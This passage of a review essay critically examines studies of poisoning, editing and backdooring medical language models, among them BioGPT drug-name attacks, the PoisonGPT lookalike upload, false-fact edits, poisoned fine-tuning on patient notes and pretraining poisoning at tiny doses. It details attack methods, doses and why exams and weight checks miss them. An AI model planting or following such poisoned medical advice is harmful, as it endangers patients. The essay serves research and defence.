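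Counting words is also a crude way to detect wrong advice. Benzodiazepines are among the correct answers to the question about anxiety, so a clean model should sometimes mention them. A word count also doesn't distinguish a recommendation from a warning. Shu and colleagues used the same measure, and one of their poisoned models mentioned McDonald's but called it a terrible fast food chain.

The paper also does not report how many poisoned examples BioGPT trained on or what share of the data they made up. Its diagram of the attack shows the same question about pain in both the poisoned training data and the test. If other questions also appeared in both, the model may have memorised the answers. The study therefore cannot show whether the error would spread to questions the attacker had not anticipated, as it did in Shu and colleagues' experiment.

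### Whether the answers still looked normal

The team used four automatic scores to judge whether someone could tell the altered models from clean ones:

- Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to another language model, in this case GPT-2 XL. Lower scores usually mean more fluent text.
- Coherence measures how close the answer is in meaning to the question.
- MAUVE compares the model's answers as a whole with the reference answers.
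- ROUGE measures how many words or word pairs an answer shares with its reference. The paper's text says single words and its table says pairs.

The comparison includes Med-PaLM 2, a much larger medical model from Google.

| Model | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, clean | 19.12 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Public BioGPT, clean | 47.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
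| Mayo BioGPT, clean | 38.73 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Public BioGPT, poisoned fine-tuning | 24.01 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Mayo BioGPT, poisoned fine-tuning | 22.09 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Public BioGPT, edited | 41.87 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Mayo BioGPT, edited | 32.09 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Das and colleagues conclude that the altered models' answers differ from clean ones only in the inserted words. The coherence and MAUVE scores are consistent with that conclusion, but the scores for ROUGE, which measures word overlap, are not. For the Mayo version of BioGPT, ROUGE fell from 1.00 to 0.73 after poisoned fine-tuning and to 0.31 after editing. Replacing one drug name in a short answer would lower the overlap somewhat, but a drop to 0.31 suggests that editing changed much more of the answer. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the edited models may produce incoherent text.

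They also say that editing led to higher perplexity and lower coherence. The edited models do have higher perplexity than the models with poisoned fine-tuning, but their coherence scores are the highest in the table.

The clean ROUGE score of 1.00, with no variation between answers, is also puzzling. It means that every answer matched its reference almost word for word, which is implausible for free text. The same Mayo model scores only 0.28 on MAUVE, which also compares answers with references. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the fall in ROUGE is uncertain.

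Poisoned fine-tuning made the answers more fluent, roughly halving perplexity, probably because BioGPT had learned from text generated by GPT-3.5, which produces far better prose. The team did not fine-tune a matched control on similar answers that named the correct drugs, which would have separated the effect of the poison from the effect of better prose.

None of the four scores measures whether the model still answers other medical questions correctly, because the team reported results only for questions they had planted wrong words for. They say that a poisoned model behaves normally in other cases, but they did not test this.

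### No clinician rated the harm

An oncology expert helped write the questions, but the paper reports no clinician ratings of the models' answers. Nobody sorted the answers into harmless, misleading and dangerous ones, and no patient or doctor used the models. The study therefore shows that an attacker can get a chosen drug name into a model's answer, but not how often such answers would harm anyone.

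The four printed answers suggest that the harm would vary widely. In one, the model says that doctors commonly prescribe Mesna for diarrhoea. It then correctly explains that Mesna binds toxic substances and protects the bladder lining, but falsely adds that this reduces diarrhoea. Someone who looked up the drug would find half of the explanation confirmed. In another, the model recommends benzodiazepines for urine retention. The reference answer, antibiotics, is also odd, because antibiotics treat infections and infection is only one possible cause of retention.

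The other two answers are less clear-cut, although all four count as successes when scored by word count. One suggests an excisional biopsy where the reference gives a sentinel lymph node biopsy, a related procedure that checks the first nodes to which cancer is likely to spread. A surgeon might find this imprecise but not dangerous. The other, from an edited model, reads like a fragment of a hospital note and lists Mesna beside prochlorperazine, a real treatment for nausea.

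The team's conclusion also goes further than their experiment, in which they put the poisoned answers directly into BioGPT's fine-tuning data and planted nothing online. They write that someone could poison a model simply by putting false data in the public domain, and suggest that a drug company would need only a few documents on the web. Those documents would first have to enter a training set and then influence the model despite all the other data there. The BioGPT result doesn't show how newer and larger models would respond, though later work on chatbots fine-tuned on patient records partly fills that gap.

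### PoisonGPT and the public model hub

Model editing threatens users only if they run the altered copy. Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the security company Mithril Security, tested this in 2023 in *PoisonGPT*. They used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" in EleutherAI.

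The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test, differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. Huynh and Hardouin take this as a sign that such tests can hardly detect an edit. But ToxiGen concerns toxic language about minority groups, so changing a fact about the moon landing should not affect the score. A history quiz with a question about that fact would have revealed the edit. Their broader point still holds, because a tester cannot ask about every fact.

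The false page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The warning did not mention the planted falsehood. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that those people probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that it was "rather unlikely" that anyone had used the model in a real product. He could not be certain, but there is no report that the model misled anyone.

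The case shows that someone could upload an altered model to a public hub under a lookalike name. Huynh and Hardouin say Hugging Face disabled the model because they had publicly admitted what it was, so the site's own checks apparently did not find the falsehood. The case is weaker evidence that such models spread, because Hugging Face does not let outsiders upload to EleutherAI's real account, and a victim would have had to mistype the name or follow a misleading link. Mithril was also promoting its own product for proving where a model came from, and Hugging Face called Mithril's framing an advertisement.

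### False medical facts in larger models

Privacy rules discourage hospitals from sending patient data to outside companies, so they may prefer to download open models and run them on their own computers. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) describe a chain in which one group downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result for others. They asked whether someone in that chain could insert medical falsehoods.

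Their experiments were much larger than the Mayo team's. They edited four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2. The test set contained 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar (it lowers blood sugar). Each edit made a rank-one change to a single layer, which holds about 1.1 per cent of the model's weights. The results are averages over attacks on individual statements, so they do not necessarily describe one model containing all 1,025 falsehoods.

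After an edit, the false completion became much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the researchers reworded the question. The falsehood also affected related answers. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several different contexts. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change. This is better evidence of stealth than the Mayo scores because it measures performance on unrelated text. But a model can lose some medical knowledge and still predict ordinary text well.

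Han and colleagues also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Llama 3 then gave a different answer from the original model 36.0 per cent of the time. The researchers do not say how many of the new answers were wrong, and some could have corrected the original model's mistakes.

When Han and colleagues compared the two methods directly, editing inserted the falsehoods more reliably than fine-tuning and disturbed unrelated answers less. The Mayo team, by contrast, had found that poisoned fine-tuning produced better text than editing. The two results can both be right, because Han and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers on the false statement itself, whereas the Mayo team trained BioGPT on fluent answers to whole questions. The direct comparison therefore does not show that editing is more dangerous than a well-made set of poisoned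 training data.

Clinicians did not rate harm in this study either. To check the test material, a doctor with 12 years' experience reviewed 50 of the test entries, which GPT-4o had written, and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement. The paper warns about liver damage from too much paracetamol and about aspirin for children as possible results of bad advice, but it reports no harm to actual patients.

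The paper says that an edit to a base model can carry over to every version later fine-tuned from it. If so, one altered model could pass the same error to many hospitals. But the researchers tested persistence only within a single conversation. They inserted a falsehood into the model, asked it unrelated questions, and then returned to the original topic. They did not fine-tune an edited model on clean medical data and test it again. The test they ran was much easier to pass, because a conversation does not change a model's weights and the falsehood could hardly have disappeared.

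Zhang and colleagues' experiment makes the claim plausible, because falsehoods learned in pretraining persisted after fine-tuning on clean data. But those models were trained on the falsehoods many times, and a single edit to one layer may be easier to overwrite. The Mayo team edited BioGPT after fine-tuning it on hospital notes, or without that fine-tuning, so their study also did not test whether an edit survives later fine-tuning.

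Han and colleagues suggest that users compare a model's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its weights, with the hash of the official version. Any edit to the weights would change the hash. This works for a direct copy of an official model and would have exposed PoisonGPT. But legitimate fine-tuning changes the hash too, so a hospital that downloads another hospital's version cannot use it to tell an improvement from tampering. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a check that uses the mathematical pattern of a rank-one change to find the edited layer, and uses the altered weights to identify the type of fact that was edited. Later fine-tuning would change many weights at once and might blur that pattern.

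## Poisoned fine-tuning of chatbots on patient records

The Mayo team attacked a small, dated model and had no control model fine-tuned on correct answers. Yang, Jin and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine and the University of Maryland addressed both weaknesses in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025). They took chatbots as capable as GPT-4o and fine-tuned one copy of each on harmful answers about real patients and another on ordinary answers about the same patients.

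### Three tasks and 1,200 patient notes

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from more than 40,000 critical care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Yang and colleagues took 1,200 discharge notes and had GPT-4 shorten them from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696. They used 1,000 for training and kept about 200 for testing. For each note they collected an ordinary and a harmful answer to three questions:

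- Prevention: should this patient have a COVID-19 vaccine? The harmful answer advises against it and gives a medical reason.
- Treatment: what is the diagnosis, and which drug should the patient take? The harmful answer adds ibuprofen and warfarin, which together can cause serious bleeding.
- Diagnosis: which tests does the patient need? The harmful answer adds an ultrasound, a CT scan, an X-ray and an MRI scan, whether or not the patient needs them.

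The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which customers can fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service without seeing the weights. They also tested six open models: Llama 3.3, three sizes of Llama 2, Vicuna, and PMC-Llama, which has extra medical training.

They measured how often each recommendation appeared, not whether it was right for the patient. The patient records end years before COVID-19, so they could not be used to judge whether a vaccine recommendation was right.

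### Recommendations before and after poisoning

The table gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation, first after fine-tuning on ordinary answers and then after fine-tuning on harmful ones.

| Model | Vaccine | Ibuprofen with warfarin | CT scan | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 / 20.4 | 0.5 / 60.2 | 75.0 / 92.0 | 45.5 / 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 77.1 | 58.2 / 88.6 | 21.9 / 85.1 |
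| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 100.0 / 12.9 | 5.5 / 94.5 | 73.6 / 97.0 | 46.8 / 98.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 86.6 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 80.6 | 40.3 / 80.6 | 18.9 / 83.6 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 93.5 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 80.1 | 33.8 / 82.6 | 17.9 / 80.6 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 95.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 91.0 | 46.8 / 93.5 | 23.9 / 90.5 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 91.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 85.1 | 38.8 / 80.1 | 16.4 / 81.1 |
| PMC-Llama (13B) | 88.6 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 74.1 | 62.7 / 86.6 | 28.4 / 87.1 |

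(The journal prints 7.06 per cent for the last figure, which lies outside its own confidence interval. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, an earlier version of the paper, give 87.06.)

Some of these results would be hard to interpret without the control models, which were fine-tuned on ordinary answers. The largest Llama 2 model recommended the vaccine to 8.0 per cent of patients before any fine-tuning, 2.5 per cent after poisoning, and 86.6 per cent after fine-tuning on ordinary answers. The harmful answers therefore lowered the rate by 84 percentage points relative to the control, but by only 5.5 points relative to the original model.

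Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models are no safer than older ones, and that GPT-4o is no more robust than GPT-4. The Llama results support the first conclusion, since Llama 3.3 added the dangerous drug pair more often than any Llama 2 model. The second conclusion is doubtful because GPT-4o changed less than GPT-4 on all six recommendations when each model is compared with its own control, although GPT-4o's high starting rates for scans left less room for an increase.

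The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so the effect did not depend on the style of one hospital's notes.

The team also produced much the same errors without training, by adding a hidden malicious instruction to the text GPT-4 received with each question. This method leaves the model unchanged, and deleting the instruction stops the attack.

### How much poison the attack needed

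The team varied the share of harmful answers in the training data for six of the models. A larger share produced more harmful recommendations in every task. The increase levelled off for CT scans and X-rays when about 75 per cent of the examples were harmful, but continued for vaccination and ultrasound. The models in the table appear to have been trained on harmful answers only.

These amounts are large compared with the Berkeley experiment, where 100 examples, or 2 per cent of the data, were enough to plant a trigger phrase. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks on complex medical tasks need more poisoned data than attacks on general ones. Another explanation is that their attack has no trigger, so every ordinary answer about vaccination directly contradicts the harmful ones.

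A newer experiment favours the second explanation. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as Chinese-language counselling chatbots. Their trigger was an ordinary expression of distress, meant to make the chatbots recommend an antidepressant by name. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the chatbots did so in 82 to 92 per cent of test conversations containing the trigger, while clean chatbots never did. With 100, the rate was 8 to 19 per cent.

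Xia and colleagues report a dose of less than 0.6 per cent, but this is only the planted replies as a share of all conversational turns. The poisoned dialogues equalled about a tenth of one clean dataset and a fifth of the other. Those proportions are still well below 75 per cent, so a model can learn to give harmful medical advice in free text from a minority of its training data if a trigger separates the poisoned examples from the rest. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

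### No trigger phrase, but some dependence on wording

The experiments in the 2025 paper used no secret triggers, although its introduction describes backdoors that have them. The harmful training examples and the tests used the same questions as the ordinary training examples, so the planted behaviour can appear whenever someone asks for that kind of advice. The BadCLM backdoor does need a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it in four clinical models fine-tuned on the same patient database.

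A hospital could check for the kind of poisoning that Yang and colleagues tested by running 200 old notes through the model and counting its recommendations. Frequent recommendations of the drug pair would be easy to spot, because no control model suggested it for more than 5.5 per cent of patients. A low vaccination rate would be harder to interpret, since the rates for unmodified models ranged from 8 to 100 per cent.

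All the training examples for a task used the same question, and attack success fell when GPT-4o rephrased the test questions, by an average of 42.65 per cent in the poisoned GPT-4o and 16.87 per cent in Llama 3.3. The fixed wording may have worked as a weak trigger. If so, a tester who asks in their own words could see fewer errors than a hospital whose software sends the same question every time. Yang and colleagues thought rephrasing might help defenders detect poisoning, but when they trained the models on rephrased questions, rephrasing the test questions lowered attack success by only 10.46 per cent in GPT-4o and had almost no effect in Llama 3.3.

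Counting how often a model makes one recommendation would also miss poisoning that has no single planted answer. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put faulty reasoning into the training examples of small medical models to make the models worse at chosen medical topics, again without a trigger.

### Scores on medical exams

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each task, then gave the model three standard tests of medical knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the ordinary and the poisoned copy.

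| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9 / 78.9 | 73.6 / 69.9 | 64.3 / 62.3 |
| Drugs | 80.8 / 80.2 | 73.1 / 71.7 | 67.7 / 61.2 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2 / 81.5 | 72.4 / 72.7 | 61.6 / 64.3 |

They describe the scores as similar, which is right for most of the nine comparisons. But the drops of 3.7 points on MedMCQA after vaccine poisoning and 6.5 points on PubMedQA after drug poisoning are probably real. Each is more than three times the standard error of the difference, if the scores being compared are treated as independent.

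A hospital would still struggle to use these drops in score as a warning, because it would have no clean copy of the model for comparison. The three ordinary copies differed from one another by up to 6.1 points on PubMedQA, almost as much as the larger drop. A model that advises 80 per cent of patients against a vaccine can score about 79 per cent on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams.

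Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend tests that ask a model to reason through a realistic case. They argue that a poisoned model's faulty logic is more likely to show there, but they did not check this. Yang and colleagues trained their models to justify the harmful advice, so a fluent explanation may be part of the planted behaviour.

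### Larger weights as a sign of poisoning

The team fine-tuned the open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices for each layer it changes. If W is an original weight matrix, the fine-tuned model uses

new W = W + BA

where A and B together contain far fewer numbers than W. Developers often share these small matrices, called an adapter, as a separate file.

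Yang and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3.3 with 0, 50 and 100 per cent harmful answers. The largest absolute values in the adapters' A and B matrices grew with the share of harmful answers, more clearly in B than in A. One possible reason is that a model has to change more to give advice that contradicts its earlier training.

They then tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the adapter's weights, replacing each weight x with x(1 − αe⁻ˣ). The largest drop in attack success rate was for X-rays, from 100 to 72 per cent. It is unclear why this worked. They say the formula shrinks large weights more than small ones, but as printed it shrinks large positive weights less. With the values of α they used, it would reduce a weight close to zero by at most 1.6 per cent.

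The team acknowledges that weight size has a more basic limitation as a warning sign, because nobody knows what size is normal without a clean version of the same model. Later work supports this concern. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested how well measures of overall size separate clean adapters from ones poisoned with trigger phrases, across many tasks and three model families. The measures scored between 0.57 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

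A detector that combined 20 measurements, including how strongly each change was concentrated in one direction, correctly classified all 100 test adapters in each family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues first had to calibrate it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family, a collection few hospitals could assemble. They also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector.

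*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that a measure of how unevenly the weight changes were spread separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the measure's score fell to 0.65 because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the poison did. Testing the adapters' behaviour worked on both sizes without adjustment. None of these adapters gave medical advice, but the results suggest that a hospital would learn more from running its own cases through a model than from measuring its weights.

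### Who could tamper with the training data

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes a model and distributes it for others to use. This attacker controls all the fine-tuning data, so the need for a large amount of poisoned data is no obstacle. For GPT-4o, they fine-tuned private copies through Azure, which would not affect people who use the standard model. But a dishonest supplier could sell a service built on such a copy, and its customers would be unable to inspect the weights.

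*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital employees whose jobs let them add to training data, including radiology technicians, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators. In one scenario, someone adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a model, and the model then favours certain drugs when a subtle cue appears.

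Abtahi and colleagues argue that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model, regardless of the size of the dataset, and that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months. The first claim draws largely on laboratory attacks with triggers and does not carry over to the attack by Yang and colleagues, in which the share of poisoned examples mattered and the effect on some scans levelled off only at about 750 poisoned examples in 1,000. The detection times given by Abtahi and colleagues are expert estimates, and all eight of their scenarios are hypothetical.

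Outsiders could also contribute poisoned data. Xia and colleagues imagine two people who volunteer for a data-collection project as client and counsellor and write both sides of the poisoned dialogues. Both would need to meet the project's entry requirements, and the developer would have to accept hundreds of their conversations. The filters the researchers tested kept nearly all the poisoned dialogues.

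In federated training, hospitals keep their records and send only model updates to a central server, which combines them. A vendor that runs this server can have more influence over the model than any contributing hospital. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines a dishonest server operator who uses invented medical conversations to plant a backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model recommends a clinic but otherwise gives the same medical explanation. Checking the hospitals' records would not reveal the attack, because the invented conversations are not in them.

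Goh and colleagues recommend that vendors document where their training data came from and how they changed the original model, and that hospital security teams verify this documentation before use. The documentation could expose changes that a vendor didn't disclose. It would be less useful against an employee who enters false notes through the usual system, since the documented source would be correct.

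### What a checking clinician would notice

Yang and colleagues did not ask clinicians to review the poisoned answers, so the chance of a doctor catching them is unknown. It probably differs a great deal between the three tasks. Combining ibuprofen with warfarin is a well-known danger that a pharmacist or prescribing software should often flag. The researchers also found answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A doctor who knew the patient's history could recognise these errors.

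An unnecessary CT scan is much harder to spot. The control models recommended a CT scan for between 34 and 75 per cent of patients, so a single extra request would look normal. Advice against a vaccine is also hard to spot, because the unmodified models also gave reasons against vaccination, such as severe illness or a weakened immune system. A doctor who sees one such answer may find it cautious, but a reviewer reading a month of answers would see that almost every patient had received the same advice.

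Another language model may not be reliable at checking a chatbot's answers for harm. When the team asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from harmful ones, its accuracy was below 1 per cent. The paper does not explain why accuracy was so low, when guessing between two equally common categories would be right about half the time. GPT-4 may have labelled nearly all the harmful answers as clean, and the team may have calculated accuracy from the harmful answers alone.

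## Medical misinformation in 0.001 per cent of the training data

The attackers in the fine-tuning studies controlled some or all of a small training set. Someone who can only publish web pages has much less influence, because their text would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus of billions of tokens. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether so small a part can still do harm in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The team, led from New York University, replaced a small share of a public corpus with false medical articles, trained language models on it from scratch, and counted how often the models wrote something that could hurt a patient.

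The attack used no trigger phrase. The articles discussed ordinary medical subjects under their usual names, so the damage could appear whenever someone raised one of those subjects. GPT-3.5 wrote thousands of articles on each subject, and their claims varied. One might dismiss a treatment that works, while another might play down a real risk. The experiment therefore measured a general rise in harmful statements about a subject, which is a less specific error than in the Mayo Clinic study, where the attackers chose the wrong drug in advance.

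### Medical concepts in The Pile

The corpus was The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets that many developers have used. The team searched it for 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They found more than 14 million mentions, in about 4.5 per cent of the documents, according to the technology news site TechSpot. Depression, strokes and blood pressure came up most often. The names of specific drugs were among the rarest terms, so there would be fewer true statements to offset false text about a rarely mentioned drug.

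Alber and colleagues then rated each dataset as "stable" or "vulnerable". They asked whether a stranger's text would have to pass peer review, expert checks or something similar if someone assembled the same dataset again today. They rated seven datasets as vulnerable:

- Common Crawl and OpenWebText, which both consist of web pages
- GitHub, a site for sharing program code and other files
- the discussion sites Stack Exchange and Hacker News
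- subtitles from YouTube
- subtitles that users had uploaded for films and television

Most of the medical mentions were in two stable datasets, the abstracts and full papers from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research. The vulnerable datasets held 27.4 per cent of the mentions, according to a summary by Amplyfi, a market-intelligence company. That would be about 3.8 million mentions, a substantial part of them from Common Crawl.

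The ratings are debatable. The team counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors usually remove false text quickly, although anyone can edit it. They concede that vandalism of a little-read article might survive, and that an attacker could time an edit for when the site is copied. Counting Wikipedia as vulnerable would raise the vulnerable share. The ratings also reflect only who can add text and don't measure whether the text is true. PubMed, as TechSpot points out, contains treatments that later research has replaced. The count also gives a passing mention in a forum the same weight as a mention in a clinical trial report.

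### How the team poisoned the models

In the first round, the team trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters, one clean and six poisoned. Each poisoned model received false articles from one of the three medical fields, at a dose of 0.5 or 1 per cent. For each field, the team generated 50,000 articles, 5,000 for each of the ten concepts they attacked, and left the other ten concepts alone for comparison.

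Alber and colleagues calculated these doses as shares of all the training tokens, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the relevant medical text. The doses were therefore very large, since only 4.5 per cent of the documents in The Pile mentioned any of the 60 concepts, while false text about ten of them made up as much as 1 per cent of all the training tokens.

The team changed the program that feeds text to the model so that it drew false articles at the chosen rate throughout training, and left The Pile itself unedited. Each training step covered about a million tokens, of which roughly 5,000 or 10,000 on average were false. This imitates an attack in which the poisoned pages have already entered the corpus, passed every filter and spread evenly through it.

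It also involved a lot of repetition. The articles averaged 600 tokens, so 50,000 of them came to 30 million tokens. A model with a 1 per cent dose trained on 314 million poisoned tokens, so it must have gone through each article about ten times. A real attacker would need either ten times as many different articles or many copies of the same ones, and developers commonly delete copies.

Later experiments used smaller doses, and some used models with 4 billion parameters. At the lowest dose, the false articles were about vaccines. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published settings and count an article once for each time the model trained on it.

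| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Dose | Poisoned tokens | Equivalent in 600-token articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 1% | 314 million | 520,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 0.5% | 157 million | 260,000 |
| 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.1% | 105 million | 175,000 |
| 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.001% | 1.05 million | 1,700 |

The highest dose is 1,000 times the lowest as a percentage and 300 times the lowest in tokens. The first-round results are therefore weak evidence of what happens at 0.001 per cent.

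### How the team judged harm

These models had gone through pretraining only, so they could continue a text but not reliably answer a question. The team gave them the opening words of a sentence about some aspect of a concept, such as its symptoms, risks or treatment, and let them write at least 30 more tokens. People then read hundreds of these passages and marked the harmful ones. Neither the abstract nor the supplement identifies the readers or states whether they knew which model had written a passage. This matters because a reader who knows that a vague sentence about side effects came from a poisoned model may be quicker to call it harmful.

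The choice of openings also affects the rate. Six of the ten vaccine openings concerned risks, dangers, safety, side effects or what a vaccine may cause, and an ordinary model may well continue such a sentence with something alarming. The comparison between models is still fair because all of them received the same openings, but the rates do not show how often someone asking an everyday question about vaccines would get a harmful reply.

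### Whether the 4.8 per cent increase is relative or absolute

The study's best-known result comes from the lowest dose. Tangermann's article for the news site Futurism, *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" after the team replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation. This could mean a relative increase, which would take a rate of 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent, or an absolute increase, which would take it to 14.8 per cent.

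The reported P value settles the question fairly well. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the poison had no effect, and Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives it as 0.03836. For two models with n passages each and an average harmful rate p, a standard test of proportions gives

n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (1.77 ÷ difference)²

where 1.77 is the number of standard errors that matches this P value in a one-tailed test, the kind the team used elsewhere in the study. Suppose that 7 per cent of the poisoned model's passages were harmful. If the increase was relative, the clean model's rate was about 6.7 per cent, and readers would have needed to judge some 39,000 passages from each model to get this P value. Even if half of the clean model's passages were harmful, the number would be about 2,700. The team read hundreds of passages. With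 an absolute increase of 4.8 percentage points, about 120 passages from each model would be enough at a rate of 7 per cent, and a few hundred if harm was more common. The increase is therefore almost certainly absolute.

The baseline is less certain. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers were wrong at the 0.001 per cent dose. Subtracting the 4.8-point increase gives a clean rate of just over 2 per cent, which would mean the poison roughly tripled the number of harmful passages. This tripling is plausible but not established, because the two figures may come from different models, which would make the subtraction meaningless. The 4.8 points come from a run of 100 billion tokens, which matches the 4-billion-parameter models, but TechSpot does not give the size of the model behind its figure.

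These figures also lack a full set of rates by dose. For 0.5 and 1 per cent, TechSpot reports only that the models produced more misinformation about the attacked subjects. The 4.8-point result is thus the only increase with both a size and a P value, and it is imprecise. A P value of 0.038 implies a standard error of about 2.3 points if the test was two-tailed or 2.7 if it was one-tailed, so the true increase could be anywhere from about zero to 10 points.

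The calculation also leaves out chance variation between trained models. It treats the passages as independent samples, but the team appears to have trained only one 4-billion-parameter model at this dose. Two models trained on the same clean text with different random settings will differ somewhat in how often they write something harmful. Tian and Rizoiu trained a second clean model to measure this variation. Without such a run, we can't rule out that it accounts for some of the 4.8 points.

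None of this makes the result implausible, since larger doses also increased harm. But the evidence for the headline figure of 0.001 per cent, the smallest dose at which the team found a significant effect, is the weakest in the study.

### Harm on subjects that nobody had attacked

TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about medical concepts the attack had not targeted. This finding is from the first round, with doses of 0.5 and 1 per cent, and TechSpot does not give the size of the increase.

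This has at least two possible explanations. The false articles looked like research papers and reached unsafe conclusions, so a model that trained on 50,000 of them several times may have learned that medical writing often gives bad advice. The effect of the false content would then have spread, much as the effect of "James Bond" spread to new tasks in the Berkeley experiment. Alternatively, training on a large amount of repetitive text from GPT-3.5 may have made the models worse at medicine in general, whether or not the text was false.

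A control model trained on the same quantity of GPT-3.5 articles about the same concepts, but with correct advice, could have separated the effect of the false advice from the effect of the added articles. The only clean model among the seven in the first round was not trained on any such articles. This control matters because Tian and Rizoiu found that extra training can lower a model's scores even when the text is true.

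If harm spreads, it puts more patients at risk but also makes the poisoning easier to discover. A hospital that tests a model on 20 common conditions might then notice a problem even if the attacker had targeted something else. The first round cannot show whether harm spreads at 0.001 per cent, where the whole effect was a few percentage points.

### Why medical exams did not reveal the poison

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the tests that researchers routinely use for medical language models. There were five such tests, with about 6,500 questions in total:

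| Test | Questions | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Indian medical entrance exams |
| MedQA | 1,273 | professional licensing exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | research questions, each with an abstract |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 272 | multiple-choice questions |
| MMLU professional medicine | 265 | multiple-choice questions |

The questions cover all of medicine, but each model in the first round had false training text on only ten concepts, so most questions would not involve any of them. In the two smallest tests, chance alone can easily produce a difference of several points between two models, which would hide a handful of extra mistakes.

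The multiple-choice format also hides errors. The test program compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers and takes the highest, so the model doesn't write anything. A model can rank the right answer first when shown the options and still write something dangerous when it has to finish a sentence about vaccines on its own. PubMedQA has a further weakness here. It supplies the abstract that contains the evidence, so it measures reading comprehension more than what the model absorbed in training.

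A third possible reason is that small models with little training often do only slightly better than guessing on medical exams, so they have little medical knowledge for the poison to remove. To that extent, equal scores are weaker evidence of stealth here than in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the poisoned copies of GPT-4o still scored around 80 per cent on MedQA.

However, a newer result with a more capable model agrees with the original finding. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated their false-capitals experiment with false statements about the spleen, the model's score on the same general exam fell by 8.0 points but was only 0.2 points below the control's.

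The team's own answer to the failure of the exams was to check what a model writes against a database of known medical relationships.

### What changes in a chatbot that people use

The team simulated the attack by building its own models for the experiment and including the false articles in their training data. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher Eric Oermann works, later wrote incorrectly that the team had injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". Tangermann's headline claim that the whole model "becomes compromised" also seems exaggerated, since the attack added about five harmful passages per hundred.

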